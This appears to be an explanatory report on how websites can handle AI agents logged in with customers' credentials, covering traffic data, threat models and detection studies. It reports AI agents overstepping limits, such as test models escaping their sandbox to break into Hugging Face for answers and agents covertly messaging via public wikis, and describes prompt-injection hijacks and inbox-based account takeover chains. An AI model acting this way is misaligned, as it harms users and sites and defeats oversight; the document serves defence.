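# Websites and AI agents that act with a user's credentials: threats, defences and responsibilities

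## What changes for a website when an AI agent logs in as a customer?

An AI agent is software driven by an AI model that carries out tasks for a user. Many agents now search for products, fill in forms, book travel and pay on websites, either by operating a browser or by calling an interface that the site offers. The companies that make or run agents, called agent providers, include OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Perplexity. An agent that works inside a user's account acts with the user's credentials, which are anything that proves a right to act, such as a password, a one-time code or a card number. The site operator, the organisation that runs the website and decides who may use it and how, then receives orders in a customer's name that the customer did not personally enter.

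For about two decades, site operators have built defences to tell people from automated visitors, or bots. They designed these defences with bots in mind that strangers sent to copy prices, post spam, try stolen passwords or buy up concert tickets. A logged-in agent fits neither category, because it is automated but a paying customer may well have sent it.

### How much traffic comes from agents

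Most published figures on "AI traffic" count something other than agents logged in as customers. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from a firm that sells bot detection, divides this traffic into three kinds. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk for building models. Scrapers fetch specific, current facts, such as a price, for an AI product to use in an answer. Agents navigate pages, complete forms and carry out transactions. In December 2025, training crawlers made up 74% of the AI-driven traffic on the sites that HUMAN observed, scrapers 24% and agents 1.7%.

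The often repeated finding that more than half of web traffic is no longer human covers every kind of automated visitor, not only AI agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, which Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote for Cloudflare, a company whose network stands in front of more than a fifth of the web, calls this "agent traffic". According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a protocol on consent to automated access, Cloudflare's figure for June 2026 was 57.5% of requests for web pages, and it does not count agents separately.

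Two counts from November 2026 measure how much website traffic comes from AI agents. Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) covers 979 shopping sites that use Microsoft's analytics service. On 28 November, the busiest day of the holiday weekend, those sites had 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human sessions, roughly one agent session for every 1,100 human ones. Clarity chose the sites for their volume of agent traffic, which probably favours large shops, so the ratio may not hold for other sites. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) found a share about twice as high. Agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over thirty days, and other bots made up 44%. Packer's data come from a two-month-old detection service with a few dozen customers, and the two services do not recognise the same list of agents,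 so little can be concluded from the difference between their results.

The share is small but changing fast. Rijo (2026) reported in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that HUMAN found agent traffic in October 2026 was 2.6 times its September level and about eight times its August level. Much of the rise came from Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. This agent can run its own browser, book travel and complete purchases. By October it sent 59% of the agent requests HUMAN recorded.

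Most of these visits are for research. In October, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages, and 1.9% reached a checkout. Clarity detected a purchase in 10,251 of about 5.1 million agent sessions between 18 and 30 November, though a person may have taken over to finish some of the orders. Visits inside accounts are more common than purchases. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that account pages made up 7.1% of agent activity in August and login pages 5.5%. HUMAN's analysts suggest that users prefer to sign in themselves and then let the agent take over, which is plausible, but page counts don't show who typed the password.

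### What the older defences take for granted

The oldest defence is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a site that lists the pages bots are asked to avoid. It works only for bots whose makers choose to comply, because nothing in the file blocks the rest. Estimates of compliance depend on what is measured. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, a vendor's running count over more than 5,000 sites, puts compliance at 98.5%, while earlier research cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that AI search crawlers rarely check the file. Both may be right, because a crawler that never opens the file still complies whenever it fetches an allowed page.

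Rate limits and IP blocklists do not depend on the bot operator's cooperation. A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. A blocklist refuses connections from certain network addresses, typically those of data centres. Both measures exploit the economics of bots. A bot is profitable because it is fast, and its owner runs it on cheap rented servers in data centres, from which hardly any real customers shop.

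A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as copying distorted letters or sorting photographs, that a visitor must solve before continuing. It separates people from software only as long as software cannot solve it.

Site operators also look at the visitor's browser. Screen size, time zone, plugins and dozens of other properties together form a fingerprint that a site can use to recognise a kind of visitor. Some systems add behaviour, such as typing rhythm or mouse movement. Fingerprinting relies on bots running odd browsers, such as a scripted one with no screen, whose properties do not fit together. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites a survey of ten thousand leading websites in which about 32% of those that blocked crawlers used browser fingerprints.

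Login is meant to identify which customer is visiting. The visitor gives a password and often a second factor, such as a one-time code that the site sends by text message or email. The site assumes that whoever holds these secrets is the account holder. A second factor makes theft harder because a thief needs both. It offers no protection, and was not meant to, when the account holder willingly gives both to someone else.

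### Why a logged-in agent has all the user's powers

A web server treats each request as new, so without some form of memory, a customer would have to enter the password again on every page. After a successful login, the server therefore generates a long random string, stores it beside the name of the account and sends it to the browser. The browser keeps the string, called a session cookie, and attaches it to every later request to that site. The server looks up the string, finds the account and carries out the request.

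The cookie replaces the password and second factor for the length of a session, which may be minutes at a bank and weeks at a shop. It identifies the account but not who is using it, and on most sites it sets few limits on what the visitor may do. The same cookie that gives access to the order history also lets the visitor change the delivery address. Some operators ask for further proof before a risky action, which is known as step-up authentication.

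An agent in a logged-in browser sends the same cookie as the customer with its requests, so the server treats them as the customer's own. The user may have asked the agent only to look up a price, but the site never receives that instruction.

### How an agent operates a website

According to Wang and colleagues, an agent usually consists of a language model, a set of tools for acting on a browser, and standing instructions from the provider. These run in a loop. The agent's software captures the current state of the page as the browser's own structured record of the text, buttons and fields, as a screenshot, or as both. The model receives this along with the user's request and a record of what has happened so far, and it outputs one next action, such as clicking a button or typing a date into a field. The software carries out the action in the browser and captures the updated page, and the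 loop repeats until the model marks the task as complete or returns control to the user.

Ordinary scripts have automated browsers for years, but a programmer writes their steps in advance. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an agent's steps come from the model as it goes along. No one can therefore list beforehand exactly what the agent will click. *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025), a talk from the web standards body W3C, notes that a model may produce different results from the same input and cannot always tell legitimate input from malicious input. Because the page's text goes into the model together with the user's request, text planted on the page can pass for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

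The loop works well enough for everyday tasks. Wang and colleagues built a mock website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, and tested seven agents on it for a thousand trials each. All seven completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes, although one open-source agent took up to ten minutes to book the flight.

An agent can reach a real site by three routes, and they look quite different from the operator's end.

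A local agent works in a browser on the user's device, either as an extension (Anthropic's Claude for Chrome) or as part of the browser (Perplexity's Comet). Its requests come from the user's home or office connection and carry whatever cookies the browser already holds. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Comet appears in a site's traffic statistics as a browser, and the Claude extension appears as Chrome with an extension.

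A cloud agent works in a browser on the provider's servers, so the site receives requests from the provider's network. The user has to get that browser logged in, for instance by briefly taking control of it and typing the password. The session cookie is then held on the provider's servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works this way, and it signs its requests cryptographically so that sites can recognise it.

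The last route is a programming interface, or API. The site operator publishes a set of operations, such as "find a booking" or "quote a change fee", and the agent's software calls them directly, without reading pages or clicking buttons. The software shows that it is authorised by presenting an access token, a string that the site issues for this purpose. Standards for this are spreading; Cloudflare's *AI Insights* tracks how many sites have adopted several of them, including WebMCP, which lets a site expose tools to agents. An operator with such an interface knows from the start that software is calling and decides which operations to offer. But somebody has to build the interface, whereas an agent with a browser can use any site that a person can use.

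### One rebooking, step by step

A customer booked on Friday's flight home, for example, might want to leave on Sunday instead. The customer asks a local agent to change the booking for no more than €80 extra. The agent can use the airline login, the customer's inbox and the card stored in the airline account.

It begins in the inbox, where it looks for the airline's confirmation email and finds the booking reference. None of this reaches the airline.

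Next the agent opens the airline's site. The site's robots.txt file may disallow bots from the booking pages, but the request comes from an ordinary browser, and browsers do not check that file. Rate limits and blocklists do not stop the agent either, because the airline's server receives only a few pages' worth of requests a minute, from a home connection that the customer has used for years.

If the airline checks the browser fingerprint, it finds the customer's own browser, because that is the browser the agent is using. The way the agent types and moves the mouse may still reveal it, as Wang and colleagues found in their tests. If a CAPTCHA appears, the model may be able to solve it, and if it fails, the customer can solve it and let the agent continue. A correct answer therefore doesn't show the airline who will make the next click.

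The agent then needs to be logged in to the airline's site. Often it already is, because a session cookie from last week is still valid. If the cookie has expired, the browser fills in the saved password, the airline emails a six-digit code, and the agent reads the code in the inbox it searched a minute ago. The second factor is meant to show that whoever has the password also controls something else belonging to the customer, but here the agent controls both, with the customer's agreement.

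The agent now compares Sunday's flights. The morning flight costs €140 extra and the evening flight €60, so it picks the evening flight and presses the button that charges the stored card. The airline receives a request with a valid cookie, an existing booking and a card it has charged before. The request doesn't include the €80 limit. If the agent had misread the page and picked the morning flight, the request would have had the same form. The same session might also have let the agent cancel the trip, spend the customer's air miles or change the email address on the account.

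With a cloud agent, the early checks fail in the opposite way. The agent's requests come from a data centre, so the blocklist catches them and the airline turns away a customer who is trying to pay. On the sites that HUMAN Security protects, the blocking rate for agent traffic reached 21.9% in August 2026, though this figure does not show how many of the blocked agents were acting for genuine customers.

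### Three questions in place of one

Better bot detection would solve only part of this problem. Even if the airline knew for certain that an agent had pressed the button, that would not tell it whether to accept the change, because a customer's helper and a thief's tool can both be agents. Websites have to replace the question "is this a bot?" with three others.

Whoever is acting in a customer's account might be the customer in person, a particular provider's agent, or a program imitating such an agent.

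A user who sends an agent grants it authority to act in the user's name, which is called delegation. A valid cookie shows that somebody once logged in to the account, but not that the account holder sent this agent. After a bad rebooking, the airline's log could look much the same whether the cause was a mistaken agent, a hijacked agent, a dishonest customer, an account thief or a failure at the provider.

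The scope of a delegation is the actions, amounts and period for which it is valid. In this example, the scope is one change to one booking, for at most €80. The airline has no information about this scope, because the customer stated the limit in a conversation with another company's software.

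## What can go wrong, and who is the attacker?

A threat model lists what an organisation wants to protect, who might harm it and how. For a site with logged-in agents, the attacker is sometimes the customer, and sometimes there is no attacker. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a test of fraud detectors on agents' payments, sorts losses by the party behind them: the seller, the customer, an outsider or nobody. A seller that overcharges an agent harms the user, not the site operator. The other categories cover four of the threats to a site: the mistaken agent (nobody), the hijacked agent and the account thief (an outsider), and the dishonest customer. Failure at the agent provider needs its own category because one failure can expose many customers at once.

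### What there is to protect

A thief who gets into an airline account can spend air miles and vouchers as well as money from the stored card. The account also holds personal data, such as passport numbers, home addresses and travel plans. Control of the account is worth protecting separately, because an attacker who changes its email address and password can lock the customer out and come back later.

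Some harm falls on people who never used an agent. If software holds seats without paying for them, other customers find the flight full or the price higher. If an agent posts spam or false reviews from a customer's account, other users have to read them.

Evidence of who acted is easy to overlook until there is a dispute. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well merchants' sites serve agents, points out that the agent has the only record of the terms displayed when it made its decision, and that record may be unreliable. *Notarized Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who can edit the agent's logs and even its operator's monitoring data, so its design has the service that receives a request sign a receipt for it. By that reasoning, the airline's log is better evidence than the agent's, but the airline is also a party to the dispute, and its log covers only one side of the exchange.

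### Where trust passes from one party to the next

The user's authority passes between several parties before a request reaches the site. The user gives the agent an instruction and access to accounts. The agent provider then receives much of what the agent reads, because the model normally runs on the provider's servers even when the browser is on the user's laptop. The site treats whoever presents a valid session cookie as the user. The model also takes in text from web pages and emails, some of it written by strangers.

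Each party sees only part of an agent's activity. The user has the conversation with the agent, the model provider has a record of the model's inputs and outputs, and the site has the requests it receives. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which is about tracing an agent to its owner, considers the common arrangement in which the owner runs the agent's software and another company hosts the model. Neither the affected site nor the model's host can see inside that software. The host can link a session to an account with its service, but the site needs the host's help to do so.

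The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats security as a responsibility that all these parties share. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* counts merchants and host sites among them and suggests that they may be able to detect an agent's scope of authority. An airline cannot detect a limit such as the €80 today, because it never receives that limit.

### The mistaken agent

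Suppose the airline also sells gift vouchers, which are nearly as good as cash because anyone with the code can spend them. One evening, a long-standing customer's account buys a €140 voucher with the stored card and has the code sent to an email address that is new to the account. The entry in the log, the server's record of requests, looks unremarkable. Two days later, the customer complains.

In the most innocent version, the customer asked for a €40 voucher for their brother, but the agent picked the wrong amount from a menu and used an outdated address from the inbox. The log contains a short, orderly visit from the customer's home connection, with a valid cookie and no failed login.

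Most of the published evidence on such mistakes comes from tests. Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describes one by the identity company Okta, in which an agent was asked for an email address in a form on a mock website. It supplied everything in its credential store, including a password and two access keys. The agent ran on an uncensored model, which lacks the usual safety restrictions, so mainstream agents may well do better. But Leogrande (2026), in *Agentic Browser Tools*, reports that Perplexity's Comet, a mainstream product, did badly in a test by the security firm Guardio Labs. Researchers repeatedly sent it to a fake Walmart site to buy an Apple Watch. It often entered the card details and completed the purchase without checking with the user, and the real Walmart would have had no record of this.

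Agents can also repeat an action by mistake. If a payment page stops responding, the agent may press the button again and place a second order. In traffic that Srivastava and Paul simulated, partly from production data, about 20% of payments failed, and 65% of the retries resulted in a double payment because the agent did not mark them as repeats. The production payments had a median of less than one cent and went to automated services, so these rates are a poor guide to shops, although the same mechanism applies there.

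### The hijacked agent

Here the customer asked only for help with Sunday's flight. While looking for the booking reference, the agent opened a stranger's email disguised as an airline notice. The email contained text directing it to buy a €140 voucher and send the code to a certain address. The model mistook this text for an instruction to follow, and the agent complied. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The agent used the same browser, connection and cookie as in the innocent version, and the airline's log has the same entry.

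*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a similar theft in a test. An agent booking a business trip searched an online marketplace for a payment service. One service's description included a false "compliance note" that required all payments to go through the attacker's address. Agents running on several widely used models sent the money there. The payment had valid signatures and left a normal-looking audit trail. Agents running on other models detected the trick and refused, so the risk depends partly on which agent the customer has chosen, which the site's operator may not know.

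Attackers are already planting instructions for agents outside laboratories. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found such instructions hidden on websites. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline in which a prompt injection was the first step towards installing an unwanted agent, with full system access, on thousands of machines. Neither report includes data on how often shopping agents obey planted instructions.

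### The dishonest customer

In this version the new email address belongs to the customer, who buys the voucher, spends it and then blames the agent. The customer may not even have used an agent. Payment specialists call this first-party fraud. Identity checks cannot expose it, because the authorised person causes the loss. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes giving agents verifiable identities, lists an owner's denial of responsibility among the threats the proposal is meant to counter.

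*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) describes how merchants and platform workers handle customers who support false refund claims with AI-made evidence. The merchants and workers ask for more pictures and videos, which one worker says such customers usually cannot fabricate. They also offer an exchange, or a refund on return of the goods, which customers who only want money tend to refuse. These checks would help the airline very little, because a customer can blame the agent without providing a photograph, and nobody can return a spent voucher.

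Customers can also use agents dishonestly before any purchase. One person might run thirty accounts, each repeatedly holding two seats until the reservation lapses, or each claiming a discount meant for new customers. Scripts have long done this, but an agent lets people do it without programming. Each account looks like an ordinary customer, and the pattern appears only when the operator compares accounts. One merchant in the Chinese study described linking suspicious claims through a shared shipping address, but vouchers and electronic tickets don't have a shipping address.

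### The account thief

A thief obtains a list of passwords stolen from another site and has an agent try them on the airline's login page, because many people reuse passwords. A crude attack leaves thousands of failed logins in the log, but a patient thief who tries one password per account, from many home connections, leaves much less evidence. Once a password works, the agent buys the voucher. If the customer normally uses a commercial cloud agent, the thief can use the same service, and the requests will come from the network the airline expects.

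AI has made it faster to collect credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group who used its Claude models. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys developers had left there. In one intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. These attacks targeted businesses rather than shoppers' accounts, but shoppers' credentials are worth stealing too.

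### The provider failure

The voucher purchase can come from a leak at the agent's provider, even if the customer gave clear instructions and the agent followed them. A company that runs cloud agents holds live session cookies for many customers at many sites. Someone who copies those cookies can use the accounts without passwords or second factors. The airline receives a cookie it issued itself, possibly from the same network as last week.

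The same Anthropic report describes an incident in which attackers, after breaking into a business software provider, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The software provider held other organisations' sessions much as an agent provider does, though it was not one itself.

Agent providers have had leaks of their own. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* covers a flaw that the security firm Check Point found. ChatGPT runs code for each user in a separate container. Containers from different accounts cannot connect to each other directly, but they could all reach one internal service, where any container could store text that any other could read.

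A provider also fails when its agents go beyond their instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had done this. The companies were training or testing the agents, and none was acting for a customer.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models taking an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The models had also entered four accounts at four other services using credentials they found exposed on the public internet.

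*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The test environment was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed. In July the company had written that the models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation, but it now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

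Independent researchers discovered another group of incidents. In early September, they reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis as message boards to share answers to a research task. Willison's timeline, in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), begins in May. A moderator of one dormant German wiki noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam, and later that month the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Researchers soon found more sites. Reuters reported at least ten in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026), and Nolan reported at least twelve in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites* (2026). OpenAI told ITPro that its review was continuing and also covered spam-like activity (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first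 thought*). On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary process for disclosing such behaviour.

Nolan reports one finding that resembles the problem of delegated accounts. Agents collected access keys that people had accidentally left on public pages, then used the keys to query an FBI site for crime statistics. The data were public, but the keys belonged to registered users who had nothing to do with the requests.

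These incidents are poor evidence of how often a shopping agent exceeds its instructions, because in the intrusions the companies had told models to break into something and had switched off or reduced the usual safeguards. The incidents are better evidence about detection. A large platform's security team caught the intruders, a volunteer moderator saw only spam, and two organisations noticed nothing. A small shop shouldn't assume that it would notice an intrusion, or that the provider would tell it promptly.

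### Why the same entry calls for different responses

A log sometimes contains clues to the cause of the voucher purchase. A run of failed logins beforehand points to a thief, and complaints on the same day from several customers of one provider point to the provider. If there are no such clues, the operator has to choose a response without knowing the cause.

| Case | Sensible first response | Cost of mistaking it for another case |
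|---|---|---|
| Mistaken agent | Cancel the voucher if it is unspent; leave the account open | Locking the account, as for a thief, punishes a good customer |
| Hijacked agent | End the session; tell the customer to disconnect the agent | A new password is no help if the agent receives it and the planted email is still in the inbox |
| Dishonest customer | Keep the records and investigate before refunding | A quick refund, as for a mistake, pays for the fraud |
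| Account thief | End all sessions; reverse changes to contact details | An emailed reset link may go straight to the thief |
| Provider failure | End all sessions linked to the provider; contact the provider | Handling complaints one at a time leaves other customers exposed |

Detecting an event more reliably doesn't necessarily reveal its cause. A double-payment detector tested by Srivastava and Paul flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice, but it also flagged every session in which a seller had deliberately provoked repeat payments, so it could not separate fraud from accident. Even telling a double charge from two intended purchases required a separate identifier for each thing the agent meant to buy, because amount, service and timing could all be identical.

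### Why the inbox matters most

A customer who forgets a password can usually ask the site to email a reset link. Many sites also email one-time codes, and some send a login link instead of using a password. *Email as a Master Key* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2018) warned that this makes the inbox a single point of failure for a person's online accounts. The worry then was that a thief might break into the mailbox, but customers now connect agents to it themselves, often for something as harmless as finding a booking reference.

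Suppose the customer has given an agent the airline login and the inbox, and planted text then hijacks it. The agent could go from one account to the next as follows:

1. It searches the inbox for order confirmations and welcome messages, which together list the sites where the customer has accounts.
2. At an online shop, it enters the customer's email address and clicks "forgot password". The reset link arrives in the inbox, the agent sets a new password, and it can now use the stored card and change the delivery address.
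3. At a site that emails login links, it asks for one and opens it.
4. At a social network, it resets the password and reads the one-time code that the network emails as a second factor.
5. It uses the social network account to enter further sites that accept "sign in with" that network, even if those sites never send an email.

SecurityWeek describes a demonstration in which the security company Zenity took over accounts on Slack and X. The attacker starts a login or a password reset, and the hijacked agent watches Gmail for the verification code and passes it to the attacker. Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and they were classified as "informative".

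An agent can also give an outside app access to the user's email. *AI browsers are here, and so are attackers* (IT Brew, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm SquareX in which Comet came across a file-sharing app while gathering material for a project. The app asked for permission to read the user's Google account and email, and Comet granted it.

Permission to read is enough for most of this chain, since the agent only has to see a code or open a link. If it can also change the mailbox, it can hide what it did. *Agentic Email* describes a message that politely asks an assistant to forward its owner's password resets and then delete them. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026) summarises an attack simulated by the security company Barracuda, in which an intruder had taken over a work account that had an AI assistant.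 The intruder first had the assistant create a rule that hid security alerts from the account's owner.

As in the rebooking, a code sent to the inbox doesn't stop the agent, but a code from a separate device would stop it at step 4. An attacker needs only the weakest way in, so it makes sense to study login and recovery together, as *The 2FA Illusion* by Wang, Arora and Reiter did for 50 major websites in 2025.

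Access to a user's inbox can even let someone undo limits that the user has set for an agent. The payment company Circle offers wallets for agents, with spending policies that the user controls. Circle warns users in its instructions never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because login codes for the wallet arrive there. Anyone who reads such a code can log in and change the spending policies.

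The online shop's log in step 2 shows a reset request, a click on the link some seconds later and a new password, just as it would if the customer had forgotten their password. The customer never gave the agent the shop's password and may never have meant the agent to go there. The agent reached the shop through the inbox, so the shop would have been no safer even if the airline had limited the agent to one change to one booking.

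## Can a site tell an agent from a person?

A site can usually tell an agent from a person in controlled tests. Researchers who recorded agents and people on their own test websites could separate the two almost perfectly, mainly by how each typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Detection is harder on a live site because visitors vary more than in tests, some developers build agents to pass for people, and people so outnumber agents that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

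### What a site can observe

A site can find evidence of an agent in the network connection, the browser's properties, traces left by automation software, and the visitor's behaviour on the page.

Besides the IP address, a site receives a list of the encryption methods that the browser supports, in an order typical of the software. These signals help a site detect cloud agents but reveal little about local ones. They are also poor at distinguishing one provider's agent from another's. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to name the agent behind each visit. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made such similar connections that a classifier using only connection data never identified Google's correctly.

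Browser properties also tend to reveal cloud agents, because many of these agents run on a few nearly identical machines. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent's browser always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, whether it reported its system as Linux or Mac.

Automation leaves traces because most agents have no physical mouse or keyboard. Software between the model and the browser delivers each click, and a page can sometimes detect that a click arrived without the stream of small pointer movements that a real mouse produces. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude drove Chrome through Playwright, a common automation tool. They concluded that the signs of automation came from the tool and not from the model's reasoning. Such signs can reveal both local and cloud agents, but a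 new version of the tool could remove them.

Behaviour includes typing rhythm, scrolling and the pauses between actions. It is the most useful signal for detecting local agents, since the customer's connection and browser look the same whoever is using them. But it takes the longest to collect, and the site has to record how every visitor types and moves the mouse.

### Seven agents and 56 students

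Wang and colleagues published the fullest comparison in May 2026. They tested five commercial agents (OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, and Meta's Manus) and two open-source ones, Browser Use and Skyvern. They ran a thousand trials for each agent on the mock flight-booking form, shop and forum, and collected 546 sessions from 56 undergraduates doing the same tasks on their own computers.

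A script on the pages recorded each visit. The researchers used these records to calculate 418 features of the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, and 50 features of behaviour, such as the time between keystrokes. They trained classifiers on 80% of the visits and tested them on the rest. Each classifier had to attribute each visit to a person or to one of the seven agents.

The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of sessions given a label that were labelled correctly, and recall is the share of sessions belonging to a label that were given it. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

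| Features used | F1, seven agents and people |
|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 |
| Behaviour only | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 |

Browser features did worst because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but no agent ran on a student's computer. The researchers warn that this result does not rule out such overlap in practice. Operators should expect it when a local agent runs in a customer's own browser.

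The agents and the students behaved very differently. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed individual keys, on average 1 to 10 milliseconds apart, far faster than anyone can type. Claude for Chrome normally filled a whole field at once, but used keystrokes when the prompt asked for them. With every agent, the pointer jumped from one click target to the next. The students moved the mouse continuously, typed more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

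Detection was also fairly quick. The score levelled off after about one minute of activity when both kinds of feature were used together, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. That might be soon enough to notice an agent filling in a long booking form, but an agent that opens a logged-in account and presses one button could finish before then.

The behavioural classifier did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 dropped to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight booking. The classifier that used both behavioural and browser features scored 0.93 to 0.97. These scores may overstate how well it would detect agents on other machines, because the agents ran on the same few machines in training and testing, and browser features partly identify the machine.

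Wang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their classifier can only choose among the visitors it was trained on, so it cannot identify an unfamiliar agent. The undergraduates in the study do not represent all customers, some of whom type with one finger or use assistive software. None of the seven agents appeared to try to avoid detection, and future versions may behave more like people.

### How far other tests agree

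Kang and colleagues reached a similar result with newer models, including a ChatGPT agent running GPT-6.1 Sol. They compared six agents with 30 people and correctly identified every agent and every person from behaviour alone. Their network results need more caution because all 30 people used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the laptop instead of human visitors. After the researchers removed the features most likely to identify a particular source, the F1 score for identifying people from connection data fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the behavioural result did not change.

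Sites may be able to detect agents without analysing behaviour. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to nine test sites with different defences between January and May 2026. Some agents got past every defence. Yet the researchers could tell all six from people and from one another by combining network data, request headers and browser properties. Their human baseline was again a narrow sample, drawn from their own computers. They also found that tools meant to hide automation often made an agent easier to detect, perhaps because the altered properties were no longer consistent with each other. Skyvern, for instance, reported New York time on a Mac where other agents correctly reported Los Angeles time.

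The categories a detector can report also matter. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to classify visitors as humans or bots, then tested them on agent sessions. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and retrained the detectors, they recognised every agent session. This result probably overstates how well the method works. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent was filling in forms and reading pages, so some of the difference may lie in the tasks. Still, an operator buying a detection product has good reason to ask whether it has a category for agents.

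These studies mostly tested agents as their makers supply them. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built to imitate people can pass current checks.

### Checks that sites already use

Wang and colleagues also put their mock website behind Cloudflare's free plan and switched on its two controls for AI bots. The controls stopped only Manus. The other six agents completed all the tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some requests from three providers' servers. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. The result suggests that the free plan gives small sites little protection against agents. It does not show how well commercial detection works in general, because the free controls are aimed largely at crawlers and the researchers did not test Cloudflare's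 paid bot management.

*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen et al., July 2026) reported a broader test of four widely used products. Two of them, hCaptcha and Google's reCAPTCHA v2, can show the visitor a puzzle. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks the browser in the background. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 also works unseen and gives each session a score from 0 to 1, where a low score suggests automation. The site decides what to do with the score. reCAPTCHA v3 matters most because it accounted for about two thirds of the 35,786 sites where the researchers found any of the four.

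The researchers first tried seven commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs for a fee, using software, human workers or both. They charge at most half a US cent per puzzle. The services solved the puzzles they supported every time, except that one had a success rate of only 58% on hCaptcha's harder setting. Turnstile stopped them no more often than the puzzles did. Their average success rate against reCAPTCHA v3 was 23%, probably because v3 evaluates the session rather than an answer that somebody else can supply.

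Only one of the agents tested as supplied regularly passed reCAPTCHA v3, and it worked in an ordinary Chrome browser signed in to a consumer account. In a follow-up with four open-source agents, sessions in unfamiliar browsers scored 0.1. Successful sessions in a browser with an established account and a history of normal use scored between 0.7 and 1.0, whichever agent was used. Changing the language model affected how often the agent submitted the form, but every completed login still received a high score.

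In these tests, reCAPTCHA v3's results depended more on how familiar the browser was than on who was using it. At the airline in the earlier example, a customer's local agent would therefore probably pass as the customer, while the customer's cloud agent might fail. An attacker who obtains a trusted browser and account can also reuse them, so the check makes each further attempt almost no harder.

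The experiments used desktop Chrome and the researchers' own test sites. Google can change reCAPTCHA's scoring at any time. Since the experiments, it has moved reCAPTCHA into a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense, though Ousat and colleagues say the verification process is the same.

They advise operators to treat a solved challenge as weak evidence and to tie trust to a particular device. One way is attestation, in which the maker of a phone or its operating system vouches that a request comes from a genuine device. This would make a stolen account harder to use on another device, but it would not by itself expose a local agent, because the agent runs on the customer's genuine device.

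### Do CAPTCHAs still stop agents?

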